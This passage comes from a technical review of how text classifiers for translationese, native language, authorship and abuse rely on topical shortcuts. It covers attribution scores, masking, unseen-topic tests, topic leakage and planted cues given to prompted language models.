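|---|---|---|---|
| *entstand* ("arose") | Translated | 0.70 | Written past tense |
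| *sagte* ("said") | Translated | 0.58 | Written past tense |
| *nicaragua* | Translated | 0.55 | Spanish-speaking country |
| *bilbao* | Translated | 0.53 | Spanish city |
| semicolon | Translated | 0.46 | Spanish punctuation habits, or an accident of the data |
| bullet point | Original | 0.36 | An accident of the data |
| *stuttgart* | Original | 0.22 | German city |

The network that first learned to predict the hand-made features was trained only on Parliament speeches. Its list includes *Barcelona* (0.34) and *spanien* (0.39). The researchers suggest that the pretrained BERT relies more on places outside Europe because its training data included Wikipedia.

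Other entries, such as *virus*, *clinton* and *soja* ("soya"), probably come from subjects that only one of the two groups of speakers discussed. Attribution scores cannot show whether the semicolon is a quirk of this collection or a trace of translation, which it would be if Spanish speakers join clauses with semicolons more often and translators keep them.

The lists also don't show how many predictions depend on place names. They rank tokens by average score, so a word that occurs in only a few paragraphs can come first.

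### How far to trust the scores

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested attribution methods in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting shortcuts of their own. They added texts to three data sets, each containing an artificial token that determined the label, and trained BERT on the result. On new texts with planted tokens, BERT was right at least 99.7% of the time, while a BERT trained on the original data got 50%. The planted token was therefore the most important one in these texts, and a good attribution method should rank it first. For the simplest shortcut, a single token, this is how often each method did so:

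| Method | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 79% | 28% | 36% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 29% | 59% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 71% | 99% | 69% |
| Size of the plain gradient | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The plain gradient, which Sundararajan and colleagues had rejected on theoretical grounds, did best on BERT. It did much worse on an LSTM, an older type of network, so the result may not carry over to other models. With the padding baseline, the one used for the translation classifiers, integrated gradients did poorly on the longer reviews and the comments. A word's absence from the top twenty is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores it. Averaging over thousands of paragraphs may cancel some errors in individual texts, but Bastings and colleagues did not test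 this.

Two models can also have the same attribution scores and behave differently. Suppose two classifiers each use two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which equal 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if it is not. One outputs x₁ × x₂ and the other outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2. If both words are present and the baseline contains neither, integrated gradients gives each word a score of 0.5 in both models. But if we delete one word, the first model's output falls from 1 to 0, and the second's falls only to 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

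A method can meet all the mathematical conditions used to justify integrated gradients and still be a poor guide to how a model would respond to a changed text. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that meets certain reasonable conditions. Others found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) lists sets of conditions that do single it out.

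*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients. Linear means that if a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution. For any score such a method could give a feature, there are two models that receive it, one whose output depends on the feature and one whose output does not change when the feature changes slightly. A test for spurious features that uses only these scores therefore can't be guaranteed to beat guessing. If it detects each dependence with a probability of at least 0.9, there are models for which it correctly identifies an irrelevant feature as irrelevant with a probability of at most 0.1.

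This is a worst-case result for flexible models, and it does not apply to linear ones. It also concerns small changes to an input, whereas removing a word is a large change. But the researchers also trained networks on tables and images, and there too integrated gradients was close to guessing at identifying the features that affected the output. They did not test text. They recommend running the model many times on changed inputs and comparing the outputs, and masking is a simple way to do that.

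### Masking names in the Parliament paragraphs

Borah and colleagues masked the names in the German paragraphs with a named-entity recogniser, a program that finds names in text. They replaced each name with a tag for a place, person or organisation, so that "John will go to Berlin" would become "[PER] will go to [LOC]". They then fine-tuned BERT on either the original or the masked paragraphs and tested each model on both.

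| Training paragraphs | Test paragraphs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | Unmasked | 0.92 |
| Unmasked | Masked | 0.90 |
| Masked | Unmasked | 0.89 |
| Masked | Masked | 0.89 |

Masking lowered accuracy by about three points at most. The differences are statistically significant, but Borah and colleagues conclude that names account for only a small part of BERT's performance. Even the BERT model trained on unmasked paragraphs still classified 90% of the masked test paragraphs correctly.

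But the masking was far from complete. Borah and colleagues compared seven recognisers on 800 hand-labelled sentences from the Parliament and used the best one, which had an F1 score of only 0.52. It found 42% of the names (recall 0.42), and about a third of what it marked was wrong (precision 0.65). It may have hidden somewhat more than 42% of the names, because such evaluations usually count a name as missed if the program marks only part of it or chooses the wrong type.

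After masking, the twenty tokens with the highest integrated-gradients scores for translations no longer included Spanish place names and included more past-tense verbs, such as *besuchte* ("visited") and *schrieb* ("wrote"). But *alpen* ("Alps") had the second-highest score for originals, and *ez*, probably from the German abbreviation for the European Central Bank, also remained.

Even a perfect recogniser would leave most of the topic in place, because a paragraph about soya or viruses is still about soya or viruses without its names. The adjective *spanischen* ("Spanish"), one of the top tokens before masking, might also survive, since it does not name a place, person or organisation. The tags also show how many places and people a paragraph mentions, and this may differ between the classes. The three-point loss therefore measures only the effect of hiding some of the names, and the classifier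 could rely more on topic as a whole.

### Replacing every word with its part of speech

To remove the vocabulary, Borah and colleagues replaced every word with a part-of-speech tag, such as "article", "noun" or "past participle". They pretrained a smaller BERT on 1.5 million tagged sentences from German Wikipedia and fine-tuned it on the tagged paragraphs. It reached 0.78, well above the 0.62 from topic labels alone. Since the tags carry hardly any information about topic, the model must be able to identify many of the translations from grammar alone.

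The 14-point drop from 0.92 to 0.78 does not measure the effect of topic alone, because tagging also removes traces of translation. For example, *sagt* ("says") and *sagte* ("said") get the same tag, and any preference translators have for particular words disappears. The classifier was also weaker, with half as many layers and much less pretraining, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the missing words.

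Some of the intended signal survives in the tagged paragraphs. Finite full verbs pointed towards translation, as one would expect if translators prefer the written past tense. The written past *sagte* ("said") is a single finite verb, while *hat gesagt* ("has said") is an auxiliary and a participle. The strongest tags were postpositions for translations and adverbs for originals. This agrees with earlier work in which the frequencies of adverbs and adpositions were among the best predictors of the output of translation classifiers, including BERT.

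A classifier can reach 0.78 under full tagging, which leaves almost no topic information, and 0.89 when only the names that the recogniser found are masked. The 11-point difference depends on ordinary vocabulary, which carries both topic and translators' habits.

### Finding the words most typical of each group

For the Reddit posts, Kumar and colleagues chose words to mask by how strongly each was associated with a native language. They measured the association using the log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior, a method Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn developed in 2008 to compare the vocabulary of political speeches.

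The obvious approach is to compare how often a word occurs in posts by, say, Finnish speakers and in everyone else's. But this gives absurd results for rare words, since a misspelling that occurs once in the Finnish posts and nowhere else looks infinitely Finnish. The prior solves this by adding a small imaginary count α_w for each word w, usually in proportion to how common the word is overall. The difference in log-odds is then

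δ_w = ln[(y_w + α_w) / (n + α₀ − y_w − α_w)] − ln[(y′_w + α_w) / (n′ + α₀ − y′_w − α_w)]

Here y_w is the word's count in the Finnish posts, n is the total number of words in them, y′_w and n′ are the same quantities for the other posts, and α₀ is the sum of all the imaginary counts. Dividing δ_w by its approximate standard error gives a score that also reflects how much evidence there is:

z_w = δ_w / √(1/(y_w + α_w) + 1/(y′_w + α_w))

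In an invented example, the Finnish posts contain 100,000 words and the others 900,000, and the imaginary counts add up to 10,000.

| Word | Count in Finnish posts | Count in other posts | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *sauna* | 40 | 20 | 2.79 | 10.3 |
| *also* | 300 | 1,800 | 0.38 | 6.2 |
| A one-off misspelling | 1 | 0 | 6.73 | 0.7 |

The misspelling has by far the largest δ, but its z is close to zero because it occurs only once. *Also* is only slightly more common in the Finnish posts, but its z is high because there is so much evidence for the difference.

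The method finds words that are typical of a group, whatever the reason. In the Reddit posts, nearly all of these words were topical, so masking them removes little else. But the Polish list includes *imho* ("in my humble opinion"), which reflects how people write more than what they write about. Masking words further down the list is likely to remove more genuine evidence of the author's first language.

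### The Reddit masking test

Kumar and colleagues trained a neural network, a bidirectional LSTM, on about 260,000 posts by speakers of ten native languages. All ten were equally common, so guessing would give 10%. They then masked the most typical words of each language in the test posts without changing the network. In a separate experiment they masked the words in the training posts as well and trained a new network. These are the accuracies on posts from the same forums as the training posts:

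| Words masked per language | Masked in test posts only | Masked in training and test posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 20 | 32.8% | 38.7% |
| 50 | 31.6% | 36.4% |
| 100 | 30.1% | 35.8% |
| 200 | 28.5% | 34.7% |

Masking 20 words per language, at most 200 words in all, lowered the original network's score by almost 20 points. Masking ten times as many lowered it by only another four. The network evidently relied heavily on a small number of words, and attribution identifies the same ones. Kumar and colleagues ranked words by the size of their gradients, and the top words for this network were all countries and nationalities, such as *poland*, *greek* and *romania*.

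They conclude that the network was primarily learning topical correlations. The masking test alone supports a slightly weaker claim. The network beat guessing by 42.5 points before masking and by 22.8 points after, so the masked words account for a little under half of its advantage. The rest could come from style or from topical words further down the list. Their other evidence includes much lower accuracy on posts from unrelated forums.

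### Why masking without retraining can mislead

When accuracy falls on masked texts, the missing words may not be the only cause. The network was probably never trained on texts full of mask tokens, so it may misclassify them just because they differ from its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this concern about images with altered pixels. The effect could be large for the Reddit network if the mask token never appeared in its training data, because the token's embedding would then still have its random initial values.

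In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out that, for one particular trained model, replacing the words certainly caused the change in output, but the change is hard to interpret. If a BERT trained to judge the sentiment of single words has its input masked, it sees only the mask token, which it was never trained to classify. Its output then depends on accidents such as the random starting weights, and so does any measure of importance that compares this output with the original.

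Training a new network on masked texts makes the mask token familiar, but it measures how well a classifier can do without the masked words. This may differ from how much the original classifier relied on them, because the new network can learn to use other words instead. When Kumar and colleagues masked 50 words per language and retrained, the words that received the most attention in the new network included *eu*, *uk*, *us* and *english*, as well as many function words. Some of the 5.9 points that retraining recovered with 20 masked words may therefore come from other topical words. A linear classifier limited to function words, part-of-speech sequences and sentence length reached only 21.2% on the same posts, though it was also a much simpler model.

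Hase and colleagues suggest adding a second copy of each text during training, with most of its words masked at random. The classifier then learns to handle masked texts, so researchers can test the same classifier by masking any words they choose. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average across six data sets. Neither Borah and colleagues nor Kumar and colleagues trained their classifiers this way.

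Masking can also underestimate reliance on topic. If a paragraph mentions both Bilbao and Spain and the recogniser finds only one of them, the other may be enough to keep the prediction the same. The classifier then appears not to need the masked name, even though masking both would have changed its prediction. The recogniser's recall was 0.42, so this must have happened often in the Parliament paragraphs.

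### Three points against twenty

The losses of 3 and 20 points are not directly comparable. Borah and colleagues measured the 3-point loss after retraining their classifier on masked texts, whereas Kumar and colleagues measured the 20-point loss without such retraining. The tasks also have different numbers of labels. The losses become more comparable if one uses only the retrained classifiers and expresses each loss as a share of the original advantage over guessing.

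| | Parliament paragraphs | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 2 | 10 |
| Words masked | Names found by a recogniser | 20 most typical words per language |
| Accuracy before masking | 92% | 52.5% |
| Masked in test texts only | 90% | 32.8% |
| Masked in training and test texts | 89% | 38.7% |
| Share of advantage lost after retraining | 7% | 32% |

The gap is smaller but still large. Retraining recovered almost six points on Reddit but none on the Parliament paragraphs, where the original classifier did slightly better on masked texts than the retrained one. Unfamiliar tags evidently did little harm to BERT's performance.

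Part of the remaining difference comes from the data. Berti, Esuli and Sebastiani (2022) show how much the data can matter in *Unravelling Interlanguage Facts via Explainable Machine Learning*. They masked names in three collections of English texts, each by speakers of eleven native languages, and retrained a support vector machine each time. With single words as features, accuracy changed as follows:

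| Collection | Unmasked | Names masked | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL11 test essays | 76.6% | 75.4% | 2% |
| EFCAMDAT2 exercises from an online English school | 54.1% | 40.0% | 31% |
| Reddit posts | 36.1% | 30.0% | 23% |

The share lost ranges from 2% to 31%, even though the type of classifier, the number of languages and the kind of masking were the same throughout. Berti and colleagues say the loss on TOEFL11 was small because its creators had already removed names. The online exercises ask students to introduce themselves or describe their lives, which encourages them to mention their home country. Reddit users write about whatever they like, and most are too fluent to leave many traces of their first language.

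Like the test essays, the Parliament paragraphs give the classifier plenty of other evidence. It was 78% accurate using part-of-speech tags alone. Only some paragraphs name a place that hints at the label, and speakers from both countries discuss many of the same subjects. In the Reddit collection, by contrast, each label corresponds to a different country, and many of the posts come from forums about Europe.

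The effect of masking also depends on how the words are chosen. Kumar and colleagues masked words that predicted the label, whereas Borah and colleagues masked names. Many names in Parliament speeches, such as those of European institutions, are probably about equally common in originals and translations, so masking them does not lower the classifier's accuracy. Choosing words by log-odds would probably have lowered accuracy on the Parliament paragraphs by more than three points, but if translators do favour *sagte*, this method would have masked that word too.

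## Testing classifiers on topics they have not seen

Masking shows how much accuracy a classifier loses when certain words are removed, but researchers have to choose those words. In an unseen-topic test, they leave the texts intact, train the classifier on some topics, and measure its accuracy on others. If the classifier has learned to associate *Helsinki* with Finnish authors, that association will rarely help it classify posts about cooking or video games.

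### How the texts are split

Evaluations usually split texts at random between a training set and a test set, so nearly every topic ends up in both. Suppose 80% of posts go into training and a test post comes from a discussion of four posts. The chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Any link between topic and label in the training set therefore carries over to the test set.

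To test a classifier on unseen topics, researchers put all the texts on each topic in either the training set or the test set. They usually use the source's own topic labels, such as forums, newspaper sections or essay questions. If there are only a few topics, they can hold out each one in turn and average the results.

Accuracy can fall on unseen topics for reasons other than the classifier's reliance on topic. Posts from another forum may also be shorter, more casual or written by more fluent people, and any of these differences can make the intended signal harder to detect. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping genre, length and type of author the same while the topic changes. They can also run the same test on a second classifier that uses only features with little topical content, such as function words. If the second classifier loses a similar share of its advantage over guessing,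 something besides topic must have changed.

### Native languages on Reddit

Goldin, Rabinovich and Wintner (2018), in *Native Language Identification with User Generated Content*, tried to identify the first language of Reddit users from 23 possibilities, so random guessing would be right 4.35% of the time. They inferred each user's language from the country the user displayed on three forums about Europe. They checked this against a thread that invited people to write in their native language, where the inferred language matched the one used for 479 of 572 users.

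They trained a linear classifier on chunks of 100 sentences from the Europe forums, each by a single user. They then tested it on chunks from the same forums, and on chunks by different users from tens of thousands of other forums. The last column of this table gives the share of the advantage over guessing that disappeared outside the Europe forums:

| Features | Europe forums | Other forums | Share of advantage lost |
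|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent words, character sequences and spelling | 70.3% | 36.0% | 52% |
| Function words, part-of-speech sequences and sentence length | 22.4% | 14.9% | 42% |
| Spelling and grammar errors | 26.7% | 14.2% | 56% |
| Everything except the user's list of forums | 69.0% | 36.2% | 51% |
| The user's list of forums alone | 74.5% | 73.6% | 1% |

Much of the fall from 69% to 36% may come from differences between the forums other than topic, such as more casual writing, because the features with the least topical content also lost 42% of their advantage. The fall is therefore weaker evidence of a topic shortcut than it looks, though Kumar and colleagues cite it in their case against topical features.

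It is also hard to know in advance which features are topical. Goldin and colleagues first treated spelling errors as style, but reclassified them as content after noticing that many of the "misspelled" words were not English.

The last row shows a shortcut that an unseen-topic test cannot detect. The feature records which popular forums a user has posted in and nothing about how they write. Many of these forums are about particular countries. If a user has posted in a forum about Finland, the feature still includes that forum when they write about video games elsewhere, so the cue works equally well on any topic.

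In another experiment, the researchers removed Irish users from the training data and tested the classifier only on Irish users, whom it should still have classified as native English speakers. Accuracy fell from 69.2% to 59.1% on the Europe forums and from 47.9% to 37.5% on other forums, compared with training that included Irish users. The researchers interpret this as reasonable robustness to dialect, but some of the ten-point loss may come from vocabulary about Ireland. The words *ireland* and *irish* are the first two in Kumar and colleagues' list of words typical of native English speakers on Reddit.

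Kumar and colleagues also tested their network outside the Europe forums. Its accuracy fell from 52.5% to 25.7%, losing 63% of its advantage over guessing. The accuracy of their linear classifier without content words fell only from 21.2% to 18.5%, losing 24% of its advantage. This gap is much wider than in Goldin and colleagues' results and is better evidence that the network relied on topic. However, Kumar and colleagues split the Europe posts at random, so posts by the same user could appear in both training and test data, and some of the original 52.5% may come from recognising individual users.

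The other forums also contained topical cues. When the researchers masked the 20 most typical words per language in those posts, accuracy dropped again, from 25.7% to 21.0%. People evidently mention their own countries when discussing other subjects too, although the unfamiliar mask tokens may account for part of this drop.

Essays from an English test allow a cleaner comparison, because the exam and the type of writer stay the same while the question changes. Kumar and colleagues held out each of the eight essay questions in turn. Their network's accuracy fell only from 62.0% to 58.3% on average. The linear classifier without content words lost slightly more, from 55.3% to 50.9%, so the network's small drop is not evidence that it relied on the topics of the questions. Holding out questions would miss a different shortcut, though, since students can mention their home country in any essay.

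All these results come from linear models or a small network trained from scratch. *Native Language Identification with Big Bird Embeddings* (2023) still lists Goldin and colleagues' result as the best on the Reddit collection. GPT-4 reached 91.7% the same year, but on learners' test essays, so we can infer little from it about fluent writers on unfamiliar topics. More recent work also has to deal with changes in the texts themselves, and *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) investigates how well traces of a first language survive now that language models are widely used.

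### Swapping the authors' topics

Authorship attribution means choosing the author of a text from a list of candidates. If one journalist mostly writes about politics and another about social issues, a classifier can tell them apart without learning their style. An ordinary test on unseen topics would lower its score, but would not show whether topic caused the errors.

In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021) designed a test to show when a classifier relies on topic to identify authors. They used 508 *Guardian* articles by 13 authors on four topics. For each run, they divided 12 of the authors into two groups of six. They trained the classifier on the first group's articles about one topic and the second group's articles about another, then swapped the groups' topics for the test. A classifier that relies on topic will therefore tend to name an author from the wrong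 group.

Without any influence from topic, about 55% of errors should still fall in the wrong group, because it contains six of the eleven wrong answers. A higher share points to topic. The table gives this share alongside the results of an ordinary unseen-topic test on the same newspaper articles:

| Features or model | Accuracy with swapped topics | Errors in the wrong group | Accuracy in ordinary unseen-topic test |
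|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0% | 59% | 71.0% |
| Word sequences | 62.5% | 79% | 77.7% |
| Both, plus counts of stylistic features | 80.3% | 64% | 83.3% |
| BERT, one model per author | 52.1% | 83% | 71.1% |
| Guessing | 8.3% | 55% | 7.7% |

BERT and a classifier using part-of-speech sequences were both 71% accurate in the ordinary test. With swapped topics, BERT was 20 points worse, and more than four in five of its errors were in the wrong group. The part-of-speech classifier's errors were distributed almost as they would be if topic played no role.

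Word sequences also led to many errors in the wrong group. But they contain useful information about style, since adding them to the other features gave the best result in the ordinary test. Masking rarer words and adding part-of-speech sequences and stylistic counts gave the highest accuracy with swapped topics, 83.3%.

BERT had very little data to learn from in this experiment. The method fits a separate language model to each author, using about ten articles, and attributes a new text to the author whose model predicts it best. The result suggests caution when using pretrained models with little training data, but it may not apply to larger models or collections.

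### Two texts on the same subject

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. Topic can mislead a classifier here even on subjects absent from its training data. People tend to return to the same subjects, so a classifier can learn to treat similar content as a sign of the same author. This shortcut works on any subject, so testing on unseen topics does not stop the classifier from using it. To prevent that, researchers have to control the topics within each pair of texts.

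In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) used posts from 100 Reddit forums to train RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to pick which of two posts was by the same author as a third. The wrong answer came from the same conversation, from the same forum, or from anywhere in the collection. They trained a separate version of the model on each kind of comparison and tested each version on all three. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

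| Source of the wrong answer in training | Tested with same conversation | Tested with same forum | Tested with random posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 68% | 69% | 70% |
| Same forum | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Random posts | 59% | 65% | 77% |
| No training on this task | 53% | 58% | 63% |

The network trained on random posts did best in its own test, but its advantage over guessing shrank from 27 points to 9 when both people were in the same conversation. Forum membership alone could explain its high score. In the test data, two posts by the same author came from the same forum 55% of the time, while a random post by someone else did so only 2% of the time. Picking the post from the same forum, and guessing when both or neither came from it, would give the right answer about 0.5 + (0.55 − 0.02)/2 = 76.5% of the time.

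Training on posts from the same conversation could teach a network the opposite shortcut, which is to avoid similar content. The wrong answer always shares a conversation with the first post, while the right answer does so only 27% of the time. Wegmann and colleagues argue that their network did not learn this shortcut. The shortcut should work much less well when the wrong answer is a random post, but the network was 70% accurate in that case and 68% accurate when the wrong answer came from the same conversation.

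They also tested whether the network matched sentences by style or by content. For example, given an informal sentence, it had to pick another informal sentence on a different subject over a formal paraphrase of the first. The original RoBERTa chose correctly 5% of the time. Training raised this to 24% with random posts, 32% with posts from the same forum and 42% with posts from the same conversation. Even the best network therefore matched sentences by content more often than by style, but the test is hard because a paraphrase usually shares many words with the original.

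Controlling for conversation leaves some topical cues in place. Even in the same discussion, a post that mentions "my husband" and one that mentions "my wife" are probably by different people. The network also grouped posts partly by whether they contained straight or curly apostrophes, which may depend more on the writer's device than on their style.

### Topic leakage

Topics with different names can still overlap a lot. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) examines a collection of fan fiction in which the topic label is the story, film or series that inspired the text. A random split of these labels put *X-Men: Evolution* in the training data and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test data, and it also separated *Star Wars* from *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*. As a result, test texts that were supposed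 to be on new topics featured characters and places that also appeared in the training data.

The researchers call this topic leakage. To reduce it, they selected a subset of topics that are as different from one another as possible. They represented each topic by the average embedding of its texts and started with the topic least similar to the rest. They then added topics one at a time, always choosing the one with the lowest leakage score:

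leakage score = mean similarity × maximum similarity

Both similarities are between the candidate and the topics already in the subset. Using the mean alone could add a near-duplicate of one topic if it differed enough from the others. With 70 topics, the most similar pair across the split had a similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.97 under random selection.

Using dissimilar topics instead of random ones lowered scores only slightly. The researchers built one model that compared only the less common words, which carry most of the topic. Its overall score, an average of four measures that run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.874 with random topics to 0.852 with dissimilar ones. The score of a method based on short character sequences fell from 0.927 to 0.926.

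The model that compares uncommon words did well even on dissimilar topics. This makes sense, because it only has to measure how much vocabulary two texts share, which it can do on almost any subject. Wegmann and colleagues changed the topics within each pair, which removing leakage between training and test data does not do.

Leakage had a clearer effect on which methods appeared to be best. The rankings of five methods on different test splits had an average correlation of 0.86 with random topics and 0.92 with dissimilar topics. In some random selections, a method based on character sequences ranked first, while in others a method based on text compression did. A single test on unseen topics may therefore favour a method only because of which topics were held out.

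### Football and abusive tweets

Abusive posts are rare, so researchers who need many examples often search for subjects that attract abuse. This can make the subject correlate with the label. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, studied a widely used set of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected in this way. Many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so the words most strongly associated with abuse included *commentator*, *football*, *announcer* and *sport*.

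Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on the set and gave it 500 new tweets containing *football* or *sport*. It labelled 70% of them abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were. This is more direct evidence of a shortcut than a lower score on a new collection, because the test targets the suspected words and shows the kind of error they cause.

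The usual evaluation gave little sign of the problem. The classifier's F1 score was 80.5, and removing 25 topical words lowered it only to 74.7. Authorship was another spurious cue. Two users had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one user had written 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could score well by recognising their writing.

The classifier's F1 was between 53 and 62 on five other collections. A change of source does not always cause such a large drop. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 85.8 on a broader collection of tweets, while the one trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 60.9 on the same collection. However, the Wikipedia set was much larger and contained more openly abusive words, which are easier to recognise.

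Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the effect of the search terms from that of the source. They drew samples of 20,000 posts from a single source, either broadly or by searching for contentious topics, and trained and tested a classifier on each kind of sample. These are its F1 scores for abusive posts:

| Source | Broad sample | Topic search |
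|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussion pages | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments platform | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Searching by topic lowered the score by 5 to 14 points, while scores for broad samples differed by 32 points depending on the source. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source can matter more than the sampling method. This weakens comparisons between collections from different websites, but not the football test, which used only tweets for training and testing.

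### A measure of translationese for different genres

Translation classifiers face the same problem when the genre changes. In *Translationese-index*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure meant to cancel out differences in genre and translator. They used two large language models to translate English paragraphs into Chinese, once literally and once idiomatically. Both versions of a paragraph have the same topic, so topic cannot predict the label.

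They then fine-tuned two copies of a small language model, one on the literal translations and one on the idiomatic ones. For a source text x and its translation y, the index is

T(y | x) = log P_literal(y | x) − log P_idiomatic(y | x)

Each P is the probability that one of the small models assigns to the translation. If a magazine article contains words that are rare in novels, both models should give it a lower probability. Subtracting one logarithm from the other removes this shared effect and leaves mainly the difference between literal and idiomatic wording.

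The researchers trained every method on paragraphs from *Oliver Twist* translated by Qwen, one of the two language models. They tested the methods on other Dickens novels and on modern American blogs, news, magazines and web pages, including translations by the other model, Llama.

| Method | *Oliver Twist*, Qwen | Other Dickens novels, Qwen | Modern texts, Qwen | Modern texts, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
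| Translationese index | 98.0% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 89.6% |
| Reward model trained on pairs | 93.5% | 88.4% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| XLM-RoBERTa classifier | 92.8% | 88.3% | 76.8% | 64.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 80.3% | 77.4% | 78.3% | 74.1% |
| Hand-made linguistic features | 71.0% | 73.8% | 65.1% | 63.9% |

XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, lost 16 points when the genre changed and 28 when the translator changed as well. The paired training data contained no link between topic and label, so the model could not have relied on one. Accuracy can therefore fall sharply on new kinds of text even when the classifier uses no topic shortcut.

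The comparison somewhat favours the index because Liu and colleagues used the correct labels to choose its cut-off between literal and idiomatic separately for each test set, while XLM-RoBERTa kept the decision rule it learned in training. But the reward model, which learns to score the two versions of a text, had the same advantage as the index and still lost 13.5 points on modern texts. The index also did well on a measure that needs no cut-off. It scored a randomly chosen literal translation higher than a randomly chosen idiomatic one 99.6% of the time on *Oliver Twist* and 95.9% of the time on modern texts translated by Llama.

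The researchers adapted Fast-DetectGPT, a method for detecting machine-written text, to this task. It was less accurate than the index, but lost only two points on modern texts translated by Qwen. This result does not show how well it detects machine-written text on new topics, because language models produced all the translations.

The index also has a narrower purpose than the classifiers trained on Parliament speeches. It measures how literal a translation is, not whether a text is a translation, and it needs the source text. On ordinary machine translations, its scores correlated at 0.57 with the average ratings given by 12 translation students. The researchers have so far tested it only on translations from English into Chinese.

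### Translationese in language-model output

In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) used a translation classifier to study whether language models write German or Spanish as if they were translating from English. They trained a support vector machine on human originals and translations from the European Parliament, in chunks of about 2,000 tokens. Citing Borah and colleagues' findings, they used function words, part-of-speech sequences and similar features to avoid topical cues.

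The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on human German, Spanish and English. The researchers then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 continue Parliament speeches from their first sentences, which kept the subjects close to those of the human texts. The classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%.

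The classifier had to label these texts as either human originals or human translations, though they were neither. It might call a text translated only because it differs from the human originals. English served as a control, since text that a model writes directly in English should show little sign of translation from English. But the English classifier also labelled some of the English texts as translated.

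Valentini and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of the Parliament corpus filtered to keep only speeches by confirmed native speakers. The English classifier then detected little or no translationese in the models' texts, so they suspect that the earlier result was noise specific to the original data set. The classifier's accuracy on human English also fell from 99.4% to 94.2%, even though the training set was the same size. Some of the patterns it learned from the unfiltered corpus may therefore have reflected who was speaking more than translation.

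The German result held up better with the filtered data, as the classifier still labelled German texts by language models as translated 18 to 26% more often than English ones. This could mean that the models work partly through English, or simply that they learned from many translated German texts. Human readers may not notice the difference. A native speaker who judged a small sample of sentences marked none of Gemini's German sentences as translated.

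## Planting false topical cues in texts given to a prompted model

Researchers can test a classifier on unseen topics only if they control its training texts. They usually don't control those of a prompted language model, and its pretraining data covers so many subjects that hardly any topic is new to it. They can instead change the text it has to classify. For example, they can put a Madrid address below an essay by an Italian, leave the essay unchanged, and check whether the model's answer changes. This kind of false hint, called a planted cue, directly tests whether the model uses topic.

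### Classification from an instruction alone

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To use it as a classifier, a researcher writes a prompt containing the task, the permitted labels and the text to classify, then takes the label the model generates as its prediction. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, found that prompts without a clear instruction or a list of labels gave more variable results and made the relevant labels less probable.

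Zhang and Salle ran the first such experiments on native language identification. They asked the model to act as a forensic linguist and identify each writer's native language from spelling errors, word choice, syntactic patterns and grammatical errors. The prompt listed the eleven native languages of the TOEFL11 essay writers and ruled out English as an answer. When a model chose a language outside the list, they told it so and asked again.

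GPT-4 scored 91.7% with this prompt and 86.7% without the list of languages. Its accuracy rose with text length and levelled off at about 1,250 characters. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 74.0%. It first answered "English" for 12% of the essays and, when asked again, almost always switched to French. Small open models did far worse on TOEFL11. *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification* reports 35.6% for Mistral 7B and 13.6% for Gemma 7B, compared with 9.1% for random guessing.

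Zhang and Salle told GPT-4 which evidence to use, but high accuracy does not show that it complied. If an essay contained both Korean-sounding grammar and a remark about Seoul, either would have led to the right answer.

### False signatures and national stereotypes

In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) set the two kinds of evidence against each other. They took 440 TOEFL11 essays by native speakers of French, German, Italian and Spanish. To keep the essays' own grammar intact, they added the cues at the end, and used two kinds:

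- A signature gives a typical name and the address of a language school, such as María García of the Madrid Language School.
- A stereotype is a "fun fact" about the writer. The Italian one mentions drinking espresso at the bar and never having cappuccino in the afternoon, and the German one mentions bottle-return machines and roads without a speed limit.

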